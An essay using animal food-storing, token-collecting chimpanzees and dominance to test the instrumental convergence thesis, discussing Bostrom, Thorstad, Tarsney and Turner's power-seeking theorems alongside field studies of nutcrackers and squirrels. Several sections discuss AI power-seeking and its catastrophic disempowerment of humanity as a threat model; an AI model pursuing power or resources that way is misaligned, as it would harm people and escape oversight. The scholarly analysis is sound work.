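# Do animals with many drives seek general-purpose resources? Hoarding, territory and dominance as evidence about instrumental convergence

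## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals will find the same means useful, and so will tend to pursue them. An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and its final goals are what it values for its own sake. Writers on artificial intelligence use the claim to predict that a capable machine would gather resources and power almost regardless of what its designers built it to do. Animals are a less common source of evidence. They hoard food, hold territory and fight over rank, but they have no single final goal above the rest. Hunger, fear, sexual appetite and attachment to young each drive them at different times. It is not obvious whether we should expect such a creature to collect generally useful things, or how much of them.

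Clark's nutcracker, a grey bird of the crow family, lives in the mountains of western North America and depends heavily on pine seeds. In late summer and autumn it fills a pouch under its tongue with seeds, flies off and buries them a few at a time in small holes it digs with its bill. Tomback (1980), in *How Nutcrackers Find Their Seed Stores*, cites a calculation by Vander Wall and Balda that one bird in northern Arizona may bury 22,000 to 33,000 pinyon seeds in a season, or 2.2 to 3.3 times its energy requirement. Biologists call this behaviour caching, a term that also covers keeping food in a single store that the owner defends.

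A nutcracker that buries seeds may want food for the spring. It may instead want seeds in the ground, with no thought of spring, or it may only want to empty a full pouch whenever it lands on suitable soil. Hunger at the moment of storing looks like a poor explanation. The conservation organisation Audubon describes the nutcracker as eating its fill and then storing the rest. Squirrels do not cache until they are satiated, so Jacobs (1991) gave each squirrel 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts before a caching trial. The other explanations are harder to tell apart because all of them would leave the same buried seeds behind.

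### Evolved function and motive

Nutcrackers breed in early spring and, according to Tomback, raise their young almost exclusively on stored seeds. Birds that stored seeds presumably left more descendants than birds that did not, and the habit spread. The evolved function of a behaviour is the effect on survival and reproduction for which natural selection favoured it, and storing seeds can fairly be said to serve reproduction in this sense. The motive is whatever state of the living animal produces the behaviour now. To say that a nutcracker buries seeds because it wants to reproduce goes well beyond the evidence.

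People easily confuse the two, and Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, offer an explanation. Natural selection is a feedback process. Designs that led to more offspring in past environments became common, so the outcome looks as if someone had been aiming at offspring. Some psychological mechanisms also work by feedback. The animal represents some state of the world and adjusts its behaviour until that state comes about. Because both processes resemble goal-seeking, people can easily treat them as one and conclude that organisms must be striving to maximise their fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes. The theory of natural selection does not require this. A nutcracker could inherit only a readiness to bury seeds when cones are ripe and its pouch is full. If that readiness put food within reach of nestlings in its ancestors' forests, selection would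 have favoured it, and the bird would not need to represent nestlings, let alone fitness.

Some biologists instead attribute the variety of social behaviour within a species to one underlying rule that produces different behaviour in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who in 1988 gave the example "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". They accept such rules as aids to building models, as long as the rules are understood as metaphors. The difference matters when surroundings change. An animal that really pursued offspring would abandon a behaviour once it noticed that the behaviour no longer produced any, whereas an animal with inherited motives would continue for as long as the old cues were there.

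On Tooby and Cosmides's account, selection can leave an animal with a bundle of drives rather than a desire for fitness. A drive is a motive that rises and falls with the animal's state or surroundings and pushes it towards one kind of thing, such as food or safety. The bundle is the animal's whole set of drives, with no single final goal governing them. Many drives reach satiation, the point at which more of a thing no longer attracts the animal.

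An agent has an intrinsic desire for something it wants for its own sake, as most people want to be free of pain. It has an instrumental desire for something it wants because it expects that thing to bring something else it wants, as a commuter wants a train ticket. These terms describe the agent's psychology, which may not match the desire's evolved function. Buried seeds gave the nutcracker's ancestors food in spring, but a living nutcracker might want seeds in the ground for no further reason, and its desire would then be intrinsic.

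### From usefulness to pursuit

Later writers most often quote the version of instrumental convergence that Bostrom (2012) gave in *The Superintelligent Will*. He holds that attaining several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The philosopher Gallow, a critic of the thesis, restates it with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. If Bostrom is right, we can say something about the means Sia will choose even if we know nothing about Sia's intrinsic desires.

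General-purpose resources, which help satisfy many different drives or goals, would suit an agent like Sia. The usual examples are space, rank, money and freedom of action.

Stephen Omohundro called the convergent tendencies of advanced AI systems "basic drives". Bostrom, writing later, avoids the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He observes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing is useful. The word needs even more care with animals, because they do have drives in the ordinary sense. A nutcracker's strong drive to bury seeds is not evidence that it has worked out what seeds are good for.

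Bostrom's statement runs together claims that need separate support, according to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes three:

- Goal Realization: certain things, power among them, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for many goals and many situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
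- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and treats Goal Pursuit as following from it. Thorstad doubts this inference. He also argues that the case for expecting disaster from power-seeking machines rests on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that leading arguments have failed to establish it.

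Thorstad doubts that an agent will pursue something just because it is useful, since one agent usually has several goals. Money would help with many of his own aims, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people seek some money, but far fewer would do serious harm to get a great deal of it. Hardly anyone sets out to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because the prospect is unappealing and only partly because the odds of success are low.

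The example shows that an agent can reject a useful means because it would harm the agent's other goals. It does not show that an agent with several goals will generally hold back, because that depends on what the other goals are about. A man with a dozen ambitions, none of which concerns other people, has no reason to avoid the robbery except the risk of arrest. Similarly, a nutcracker may leave a heavy crop of cones alone because it fears a hawk in the next tree, but a rival nutcracker's hunger will not deter it unless it has some drive that responds to that hunger.

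Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends convergence against Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad. He makes "a wide range of goals" precise by supposing that we know nothing about the agent's goals and treating them as a random draw. A utility function *u* gives each of a finite set of possible outcomes a number between 0 and 1. The draw is symmetric, meaning that swapping the numbers among the outcomes yields an equally likely function. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with a randomly drawn *u*, who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that power meets this standard in several versions. But he cautions that in many choices nobody can rank the options by power without already knowing what the agent wants, so the thesis may be less predictive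 than it appears. It is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a nutcracker does not have.

The definition fits animals awkwardly because it assumes one function that ranks every outcome, and a set of drives may not behave that way. If hunger and fear trade off at steady rates, one can write the drives as a single utility function with many terms, and Tarsney's reasoning applies. If whichever drive is strongest at the moment takes over, there may be no such function. An animal's drives are also not a random draw, since selection kept the ones that had served its ancestors.

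Thorstad raises a related objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They reassign an agent's rewards among the possible states in every permitted way, and prove that when one choice leaves more options than another, at least as many reassignments favour the choice with more options. Thorstad replies that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting reassignments. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. An agent's likely goals depend on the process that formed them, which for animals is selection followed by a lifetime of learning.

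### Three questions for each case

When an animal gathers a lot of something, three questions help decide whether that is evidence for any of these claims.

*Does the animal acquire more than its current need requires?* Surplus acquisition means getting or defending more than the animal currently needs. An animal that stops once it has met today's needs leaves the thesis little to explain. If the animal has to defend a resource against others, it also loses something by doing so. Biologists use the term economic defendability for cases where the animal gains more from defending the resource than it loses.

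Instrumental convergence is about means that suit many ends, so a huge quantity of something with a single use is weak evidence for it. Pine seeds, for example, feed the nutcracker and its young but do little else for them. Dominance rank, an animal's place in the order of who gives way to whom, is a more promising candidate because high rank could bring food, mates and safety. But the animal might want rank for the sake of only one of these, or for none of them.

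*Does the behaviour come from foresight, from learning or from an inherited drive?* Bostrom expects intelligent agents to pursue useful means because they recognise them as useful, and to recognise more of them as they become more intelligent. In an animal this would be foresight, which means representing a later want and acting now to meet it. An animal that has simply learned repeats what worked before and need not know why it worked. An animal with an inherited drive doesn't need even that earlier success, because selection has already favoured animals that wanted the thing.

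Tomback compared the holes that nutcrackers dug with the seed coats left beside them, and her data suggest that the birds find most of their caches by remembering their locations. This memory can be mistaken for foresight, but a bird that knows in April where its seeds are may not have been thinking of April when it buried them.

An inherited drive for a resource is some evidence for Goal Realization, since it indicates that the resource helped the animal's ancestors reproduce. But reproduction is only one outcome, so if many species have evolved the same drive, that shows that the resource is useful for reproduction in many ways of life, not that it is useful for many different final goals.

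Surplus is the easiest of these features to observe, but it is weak evidence on its own. Any store is more than an animal needs when it is full, so the size of the surplus depends on the period and the number of animals one counts. Tomback (1980) estimated that a nutcracker in the eastern Sierra Nevada may store as many as 32,000 whitebark pine seeds. That is up to three times its own requirement for spring and summer, and a smaller multiple if it has young to feed. Tomback (1982), in *Dispersal of whitebark pine seeds by Clark's nutcracker*, gives a similar number of seeds but estimates that they are three to five times the bird's requirement. She adds that parents feed stored seeds to juveniles, and that the population as a whole probably stores an excess in some years.

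Theft also affects how much a bird needs to store. In March 1978 Tomback buried 20 artificial caches at sites in the Sierra Nevada, and when she dug them up three months later, rodents had emptied 17 of them (85 per cent). If a bird loses a share *p* of what it buries, it must bury 1/(1 − *p*) times its need to end up with enough. A bird that stores 2.2 to 3.3 times its requirement therefore has nothing to spare if it loses about 55 to 70 per cent. The experiment does not establish the real rate of loss, because the caches were few, the seed was commercial, and Tomback thought that rodents had probably taken a smaller share of real caches by April and May. Still, much of the apparent excess is quite possibly insurance against theft.

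A store larger than the bird and its young could later use would not show whether the bird had foreseen the winter and overestimated it, or had buried whatever it could carry while the cones lasted. Its size would also not show why the bird stopped. The bird might have a bounded motive, meaning that beyond some level it wants no more, even if getting more would take no effort. Or it might have only bounded capability, meaning that it would have kept burying seeds if the cones had not run out, the snow had come later or other birds had not reached the trees first.

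## Three ways a bundle of drives can lead to resource-seeking

Hunger moves an animal to eat and thirst moves it to drink, but neither gives it an obvious reason to gather food it won't eat today or to guard a spring when it isn't thirsty. An animal with such drives could still come to do these things through foresight, learning or an inherited liking for the resource itself. The behaviour might look the same in all three cases, but the animal would stop gathering or guarding at a different point in each.

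### An animal with no reason to store

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical model of an animal that acts on its bodily needs. The body regulates several variables, such as temperature, glucose and water, and each has a set point, its ideal level. The model's "drive" is the distance of the body's whole state from its set points, so it pools hunger, thirst and every other need in one number. If the animal is *a* units short of food and *b* units short of water, the drive is

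*D* = (*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

where *n* and *m* are constants that set how steeply the drive climbs as the deficits grow. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

A thirsty animal gets reward from drinking until it reaches its set point. If it drinks past that point, the drive rises again and the reward is negative.

Rewards of this kind cannot keep accumulating. Over a run of steps they add up to (*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … , where the middle terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the first drive and the last. Real animals discount later rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones. Keramati and Gutkin prove that such an animal gets the most reward from exactly the behaviour that minimises its discounted deviations from its set points. It does best by staying at those set points, so its motive is bounded.

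Suppose this animal has no deficit today. Tomorrow it will be either 3 units hungry or 4 units thirsty, with equal chance and never both. Let *m* equal *n*, so that a single deficit of 3 produces a drive of 3. Today the animal finds a supply of food, a supply of water, or a patch of ground with both berries and a spring, which could relieve either need. Any of these would last until tomorrow, and the table shows the reward each would bring then.

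| What the animal holds | If hungry | If thirsty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Food | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Water | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A store for either need | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Two stores for either need | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The patch is a small general-purpose resource. It is worth more than food or water alone but no more than the two together, and a second patch adds nothing because the first has already met whichever need arises. These conclusions do not depend on setting *m* = *n*. Keramati and Gutkin make *n* larger than *m*, so that a large deficit counts disproportionately, to reproduce several features of animal behaviour, such as a preference for a steady supply over a risky one. If *n* is twice *m*, the averages become 4.5 for food, 8 for water and 12.5 for the patch, and a second patch still adds nothing.

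All of these rewards come tomorrow. Today the animal is at its set points, and taking the patch changes nothing in its body. Its drive stays at zero, so the reward is zero. If it ate the berries now, it would overshoot, and the reward would be negative. An animal with no foresight, no relevant experience and no inherited liking for such places would therefore not pursue the patch, even though the patch would help it whichever need arose, which is roughly what Thorstad's Goal Realization requires.

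### Foresight

Thomas Hobbes described the route through foresight in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 11, he denies that people have any final end, an "utmost aim" or "greatest good" in which a satisfied mind could rest. He describes happiness as a progress of desire from one object to the next, and says that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses have stopped. This resembles a bundle of drives. Hobbes holds that everyone shares a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death, even though we might expect such varied desires to lead people in many directions.

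In the previous chapter, Hobbes defines a man's power broadly, as his "present means" of obtaining things, and counts riches and honour as forms of it alongside command. He argues, roughly, that people want to secure the way to whatever they will desire later, as well as to enjoy a thing once. Power helps with many desires, but people cannot secure the power they already have without getting more. Hobbes allows that some people seek more because they hope for a more intense pleasure or cannot be content with moderate power, but he thinks even a man who could be content has a reason to keep acquiring it.

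An animal that could represent tomorrow's needs would value the patch of berries and water at 3.5 today, or slightly less if it discounts the future. It would have no use for a second patch unless it might lose the first. If rivals take over each patch before morning with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first is worth 3.5(1 − *p*). The second matters only if the first is lost, so it adds 3.5(1 − *p*)*p*, and the third adds 3.5(1 − *p*)*p*². With *p* at one half, these come to 1.75, about 0.88 and about 0.44. The risk of loss gives the animal a reason to hold more than it could use, but each additional patch is worth half as much as the one before. If securing a patch takes effort equivalent to 0.5, the animal stops at two.

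The people Hobbes describes do not stop so soon. I think this is because their rivals do not behave like random accidents. Hobbes writes that one competitor reaches his desire by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling another. If my safety depends on being stronger than my neighbour, and he reasons the same way about me, no fixed amount of power is enough for either of us. This race requires both foresight and rivals who can turn what they hold into a threat. A solitary animal that occasionally loses a store to mice does not face such rivals.

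Hobbes also says that the desire for ease and sensual pleasure, the fear of death and the love of knowledge dispose people to obey a common power. Kings who have secured their position at home and abroad turn to fame, comfort or admiration. So even on his account, the inclination to seek power competes with other motives, and for many people submission is the better way to a contented life. He supports all this with general observations about people, not systematic evidence. His argument also applies only to creatures that can act for the sake of wants they do not yet feel.

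### Learning

An animal without foresight might still come to value a resource because good things have followed it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A stimulus that has accompanied a primary reward, such as food, comes to sustain behaviour on its own. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes an early case in which B. F. Skinner paired a clicking sound with food and found that the click could then reinforce lever pressing when no food came. Dog trainers who use clickers rely on the same effect.

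The animal with the berry patch could learn this way if it faced the same choice every day. Suppose it keeps a running estimate of what taking a patch is worth, starting at zero, and each day moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward the value it gets. On average, the estimate will be about 2.3 after ten days and about 3.35 after thirty, close to the true 3.5. The animal never needs to think about tomorrow, but it does need some way to credit today's act with tomorrow's relief, which is hard when the delay is long.

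Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals do learn to act before a deficit arises. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature. Researchers gave animals daily ethanol injections, each preceded by a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers presented the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to counteract the cooling before it began. In the simulation, the reward for each response is the discounted sum of the reductions in drive over the next 24 hours, and the simulated animals learn to choose the warming response. Behaviour that looks like preparation for the future can therefore come from a history of reward. However, these animals had a reliable cue and a delay of hours, whereas a nutcracker may wait months to eat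 its seeds.

The same mechanism lets value pass from food to things that lead to food. Keramati and Gutkin give money as an example. They note that Clark Hull's older drive-reduction theory, which inspired theirs, had trouble explaining money's value because a coin relieves no bodily need. They support their model mainly by simulating published experiments. Other researchers have since tested it against new kinds of data. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, tests it against dopamine responses to salt.

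Chimpanzees provide the best-known evidence of animals working for something like money. *Token Reinforcement*, an article from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, traces this research to experiments by Wolfe in 1936 and Cowles in 1937 at the Yerkes primate centre. Their chimpanzees earned coin-like tokens and could exchange them for food. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both experiments, and a later one by Cláudia Sousa and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, as showing that chimpanzees can relate the value of food to a token and respond to the two in similar ways. A token has no use of its own, so the animals must have learned to value it.

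Sousa and Matsuzawa's 2001 experiment also bears on accumulation. Chimpanzees earned tokens by solving matching problems on a touch-sensitive screen and could exchange them for food at a computerised vending machine (Matsuzawa and Biro, 2016, *Cláudia Sousa's parallel efforts in the laboratory and in the field*). Without being trained to save, they began collecting several tokens before cashing them in.

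Several less interesting explanations fit this behavior as well as the beginning of an appetite for wealth does. A chimpanzee that works in batches switches less often between screen and machine. It may find the tokens rewarding in themselves, as conditioned reinforcement would predict, and so have little reason to hurry. It may also be planning a larger meal. The chimpanzees did eventually spend their savings, and nothing in the description suggests that their hoards grew from one session to the next. We'd expect this pattern if they still valued the tokens for the food they could get with them.

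A token that buys only one food is also a poor model of a general-purpose resource. Sousa came closer in further work, which Matsuzawa and Biro also describe. Chimpanzees could buy either ordinary food or a key to a box that held a highly prized food, and they bought the key and opened the box. In another experiment they chose between two foods for each token, which let Sousa rank their preferences. The same kind of token could now buy different foods, but it still bought only food. A better test would offer tokens that also bought water, warmth or company, and check whether a well-fed chimpanzee still worked for them.

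Other primates have shown clearer limits. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* reviews experiments in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could combine the values of different tokens. In other experiments, monkeys did not use tokens to obtain a reward at all, or failed to plan their use to get more later. Learning that an object brings food does not seem to be enough for an animal to manage a stock of such objects.

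A learned taste for a resource also depends on the resource continuing to bring rewards. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water gradually stopped after the researchers disconnected the key. Someone who learns to value money might likewise lose interest if it bought nothing, although people may also come to want money as an end in itself. The animal in the example will stop at one patch if it learns the value of a second patch separately from the first, because it will find that the second adds nothing. If it learns only that taking patches is good, it may go on taking them for some time before its estimate of their value falls.

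### Selection

An animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. A young bird in its first autumn has never seen a winter, and if it stores too few seeds, it may starve before it can learn to store more. Selection can still produce hoarding, because it favours birds that already like burying seeds when their first autumn comes.

Keramati and Gutkin's model has a term that can represent such a liking, although they introduce it for another purpose. To explain why animals overeat very palatable food, they add a bonus *T* that does not depend on need:

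*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after) + *T*

Simulated animals began 50 units below their set point. Those with ordinary food settled at the set point, while those with tastier food of the same nutritional content settled above it. Their eating was still limited, because each extra meal took them further above the set point, and the penalty for this eventually cancelled the bonus for taste.

The same bonus can be attached to storing food. When a bird buries a seed, its body doesn't change, so the first two terms cancel and the whole reward is *T*. The bonus is as large for the hundredth seed as for the first, and no growing penalty offsets it. The overfed animal stops eating because the model includes its stomach, but the model has no set point for buried food. Unless the liking for storing weakens as the store grows, the bird will stop only when it runs out of seeds or daylight, or when hunger,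 fear or fatigue becomes stronger than the liking.

To see how large we would expect the bonus to become, imagine birds that differ only in *T* and face the uncertain tomorrow of the earlier example, where making a store takes effort *c*. Birds with *T* below *c* never store and suffer an average deficit of 3.5. Birds with *T* above *c* store and suffer none. If the deficit reduces the number of young by more than the effort does, the second group will spread. But suppose no bird could make more than one store before the snow came. A bird that would be satisfied with one store and a bird that would make a hundred if it could would then behave identically and leave equally many descendants, so selection could not favour stopping at one.

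For this reason, an inherited liking might be less tied to need than foresight or learning. An animal with foresight stops when it has covered the needs it expects, and one that relies on learning tends to stop when the resource is no longer rewarding. An animal with an inherited liking stops early only if excess put its ancestors at a disadvantage, for example by taking time they could have spent feeding or watching for hawks. This will have been true of many animals, so the thought experiment does not show that inherited desires are usually unbounded. But we can't infer that a desire has a limit from the fact that the animal has always stopped.

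Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the set points and the constants *m* and *n* as parameters that evolution has adjusted, but they do not model that process. Their simulated animals start with a fixed definition of reward and learn within one lifetime, so their results support the route through learning much more directly than the route through selection.

### A measure of general usefulness

Each route leads to a resource because the resource is useful for several needs. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide a way of measuring this. They describe the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and that action. A reward function *R* gives every state a number. For any *R* there is a highest total of discounted reward that an agent could get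 from a state *s*, its optimal value *V*(*s*). They then average over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The discount rate *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more future rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer control. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step.

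Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the idea for a wider audience with an agent that can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and then stays with its choice. The rewards for the three are random numbers between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent can expect ½ with one option, ⅔ with two and ¾ with three. Each new option increases POWER, but the gains shrink quickly, from 1/6 for the second option to 1/132 for the eleventh. Under these assumptions, an agent that had to give up even a little reward for each new option would soon do better to stop adding them.

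The berry patch fits this scheme if we treat the animal's two possible needs as the random reward functions. Its value of 3.5 is then the average of the best the animal could do under each need, ignoring the rescaling in the formula. Turner and colleagues can use the average to describe an observer's uncertainty about what an unknown agent wants. The animal's average is over needs it will have at different times, which is closer to Hobbes.

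Both averages depend on the weights. If the chance of thirst tomorrow is *q*, then food is worth 3(1 − *q*), water 4*q* and the patch 3 + *q*. If the animal is certain to be thirsty, the patch is worth no more than water alone. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence. One can even pick a distribution of rewards that gives an inescapable dead end the highest POWER. Their theorems deal with this by counting rearrangements of the rewards, the method Thorstad objects to. Counting is less necessary for a real animal, because biologists can observe how often it is hungry or thirsty.

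A more serious difference is that POWER is calculated for an agent that makes the best possible use of its position, whereas the animal in the example had the patch within reach and walked past it. Even a perfect agent will not always move towards higher POWER. Turner's post describes a small world in which one path leads to a dead end and the other keeps a later choice open. For one skewed distribution of rewards and an agent that cares little about the future, the dead end has about a 91 per cent chance of being the best choice. He also points out that agents usually spend power after they have gained it, as consumers spend money.

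In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the post. He still considered it "correct in its narrow technical claims", but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in machine learning. He referred readers instead to his argument that trained systems don't aim at reward, and to follow-up work that doesn't assume optimal behaviour. Something similar holds for animals. A squirrel that learns from reward isn't necessarily trying to get as much of it as possible, and it may behave quite differently from an optimal agent with the same needs.

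## Food storing: how much is stored and why

Animals that store food lose some of it to thieves, rot and germination, and how much they lose depends partly on where they put it. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) describes a range of storing strategies between two extremes. A larder hoarder repeatedly brings food to one place, such as a nest, and defends it. A scatter hoarder puts food into each hiding place only once and leaves it unguarded. North American red squirrels mostly keep larders, eastern grey squirrels scatter their nuts, and chipmunks do both.

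A larder is easy to remember, but *A Game of Hide and Seek* notes that a thief who finds it can take a great deal, so the owner has to guard it. Red squirrels advertise ownership with a rattling call, and those with familiar neighbours spend less energy on defence. A scatter hoarder risks little at any one site but has to find the sites again. Tomback estimated that one nutcracker makes about 7,700 caches of whitebark pine seed a year. The ecologist Anders Brodin suggests that a long-lasting memory for so many places may place a heavy demand on the body. Members of the crow family seem to have such a memory, while tits, small woodland birds that also store food for the winter, apparently do not.

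A thief that finds one cache will search the ground nearby, so scattered food is safer when the caches are far apart. But storing and retrieving food takes more effort when caches are spread out, as Rong, Yang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*. Robin and Jacobs call scatter hoarding "the best of a bad job" for squirrels that cannot defend a larder. Storage also depends on the type of food. Acorns and hickory nuts germinate within months, whereas seeds inside a cone keep well in a red squirrel's midden, the cold, damp heap of cone scales that builds up where it feeds.

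### Measured stores and estimated needs

A nutcracker makes thousands of caches, too many for researchers to follow, so they estimate the size of its store from how fast it works. In *Foraging of Clark's Nutcrackers on Rapidly Changing Pine Seed Resources*, Vander Wall (1988) timed birds pulling seeds from cones in the mountains of north-western Utah in the autumns of 1978 and 1980, and measured the weight and energy content of sample seeds. From this he calculated how long a bird took to fill its pouch, then combined the result with information on how it carried and buried its loads over a harvest of roughly 50 to 75 days. His two estimates of the energy stored were 1.8 and 2.6 times what a bird needs to survive the winter at subalpine elevations.

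An error in any of these rates produces an error in the total. Seed counts alone are also a poor measure of how much food a bird has. Vander Wall found that a ripe singleleaf pinyon pine seed held about 8.0 kilojoules and a ripe limber pine seed about 2.4, so 10,000 of the first contain more energy than 30,000 of the second. This difference may explain some of the variation in the range that Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025) give in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, from 20,000 to over 100,000 seeds per nutcracker each autumn.

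The estimate of need is just as uncertain. Vander Wall's ratios cover only the winter, and how heavily the birds rely on their stores in spring and summer seems to vary. *Clark's Nutcracker Breeding Season Space Use and Foraging Behavior* reports 358 observations of radio-tagged birds feeding during the 2011 breeding season, only two of which involved seeds from caches. In 2012, 26 of 293 did. The observer could not identify the food in a third or more of the observations, in which birds fed from the ground, so the true share may be higher. Where birds live mainly on insects in spring, they need fewer seeds, and the apparent surplus is larger.

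The share of the surplus that could be insurance against theft depends on where the bird lives. Tomback cites reports on the Eurasian nutcracker in which rodents took 20 per cent of caches in forest, 74 per cent in tundra and, in another study, 80 per cent. A bird facing those losses would have to bury 1.25, 3.8 or 5 times what it meant to eat. But theft cannot explain every surplus. *The effect of dominance on food hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001) states that scatter-hoarding birds with large winter territories normally have very low losses.

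A nutcracker's surplus seeds seem to be poor insurance against a failed crop the following year. Daw and colleagues note that nutcrackers may leave their breeding range or skip a breeding season when cones are scarce, which they would have less reason to do if last year's leftovers could feed them. The leftovers may be of little use partly because they germinate. When Tomback dug up her 20 experimental caches in June, the only one still intact had sprouted several weeks earlier.

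Insurance also doesn't explain why the birds stop when they do. The nutcrackers Vander Wall observed arrived before sunrise and harvested through the day. They mostly stopped storing between late October and mid-November, when the cones were almost empty. In 1980, when the pinyon crop was larger, they were still harvesting when he ended his observations in early November. These observations don't suggest that a bird stops once it has buried enough, so they give no evidence that its motive to store is bounded.

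A red squirrel's food needs should be measured over several years rather than a single winter. Robin and Jacobs describe its larder as a multi-year hoard that carries it through years without cones, so a squirrel with three winters' worth of cones has no surplus if the next two crops fail.

Acorn woodpeckers store acorns in granaries built by generations of birds, according to Strauss and Shizuka (2022) in *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies*. The relevant need is therefore the whole group's, including members that did not build the granary. Daw and colleagues cite reports that acorn woodpeckers in Central and South America store considerably less than those in North America. Milder seasons may give the southern birds less reason to store, but a difference in acorn supply could also explain the pattern.

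Honeybees also store for a group. A worker that gathers nectar in summer usually dies before the colony eats the honey in winter, so the honey should be compared with what the colony eats rather than what the worker eats. Colonies often survive after beekeepers take some of their honey, which suggests that they store a surplus in good seasons. However, many beekeepers replace the honey with sugar, and a managed hive may have more storage space than a hollow tree.

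### Why theft does not put an end to storing

*Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding* (Zwolak, Clement and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 1978 model by Malte Andersson and John Krebs. In the model, scatter hoarding can evolve when owners are substantially more likely to recover their caches than foragers who do not know where the caches are. Without that advantage, animals that stored nothing and ate their neighbours' caches would avoid the work of storing, and we might expect them to leave more descendants until no storers remained.

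A single hidden item is enough to show the reasoning. Suppose its owner recovers it with probability *r*, each other member of the group finds it with probability *s*, and hiding it costs a fraction *c* of its value. On average the owner gains *r* − *c*, while a freeloader gains *s*. The owner does better than the freeloader only if

*r* − *s* > *c*

If the owner has a 40 per cent chance of finding a stored item and each rival has a 10 per cent chance, storing beats freeloading as long as the owner loses less than 30 per cent of the item's value by storing it. If every animal has the same chance, an owner that loses anything by storing does worse than a freeloader.

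Falling behind a neighbour does not always matter, however. Brodin and colleagues cite a later model by Tom Smulders in which storing evolves without any recovery advantage, and they note that small flocks may help. Suppose each of five birds is equally likely to find a hidden item worth 1. The bird that hides it loses 0.1 by doing so and recovers it a fifth of the time, for an average net gain of 0.1. Each of its flockmates gains 0.2 on average and loses nothing. The storer gains less than its flockmates, but it would be worse off if it stopped storing. Storing can persist if the bird competes for breeding places mainly with birds from other flocks.

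In Brodin and colleagues' model, a dominant bird can steal from a subordinate but not the reverse. If owners are no more likely than thieves to recover stored food, the dominant bird should store nothing under the conditions they treat as typical. If the subordinate is four times as likely as the thief to recover its food, it is best for the dominant bird to store 22,943 items and the subordinate 31,615. They know of no species in which high-ranking birds refrain from storing, and they take this as a sign that owners do have an advantage in recovering their food.

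Field experiments support the same conclusion. *Food Storing in the Paridae* (Sherry, 1989) describes one in which researchers located seeds that marsh tits had hidden and placed extra seeds in similar spots 10 and 100 centimetres away. The birds' own seeds disappeared after an average of 7.7 daylight hours, compared with 13.5 for the seeds 10 centimetres away and 20.4 for those 100 centimetres away. Later researchers fitted marsh tits with small magnets and put detectors at the caches, which confirmed that the bird that hid the food came back for it, usually within a day or two. Retrieving food quickly makes sense for marsh tits because they may lose 20 per cent or more of their caches each day, which would leave only about a tenth after ten days.

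The advantage is smaller in rodents. Zwolak and colleagues report that in most studies, owners are only two to four times as likely as other animals to recover a cache. One proposed explanation is that rodents steal from each other so regularly that their losses roughly cancel out. Zwolak and colleagues offer another, based on trees that produce a heavy crop of seeds every few years. Many mice starve between heavy crops, so few thieves are left when the next one falls. The mice also have so much to eat then that giving up a seed does them little harm. In the model, a mouse that eats *x* seeds in autumn has *bx*/(*h* + *x*) young, where *b* is the largest possible litter and *h* is the number of seeds needed for half of it. Once the mouse has eaten *h* seeds, another seed adds only a quarter as much to its litter as the first one did, so it has much more reason to store that seed.

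### A lean season of unknown length

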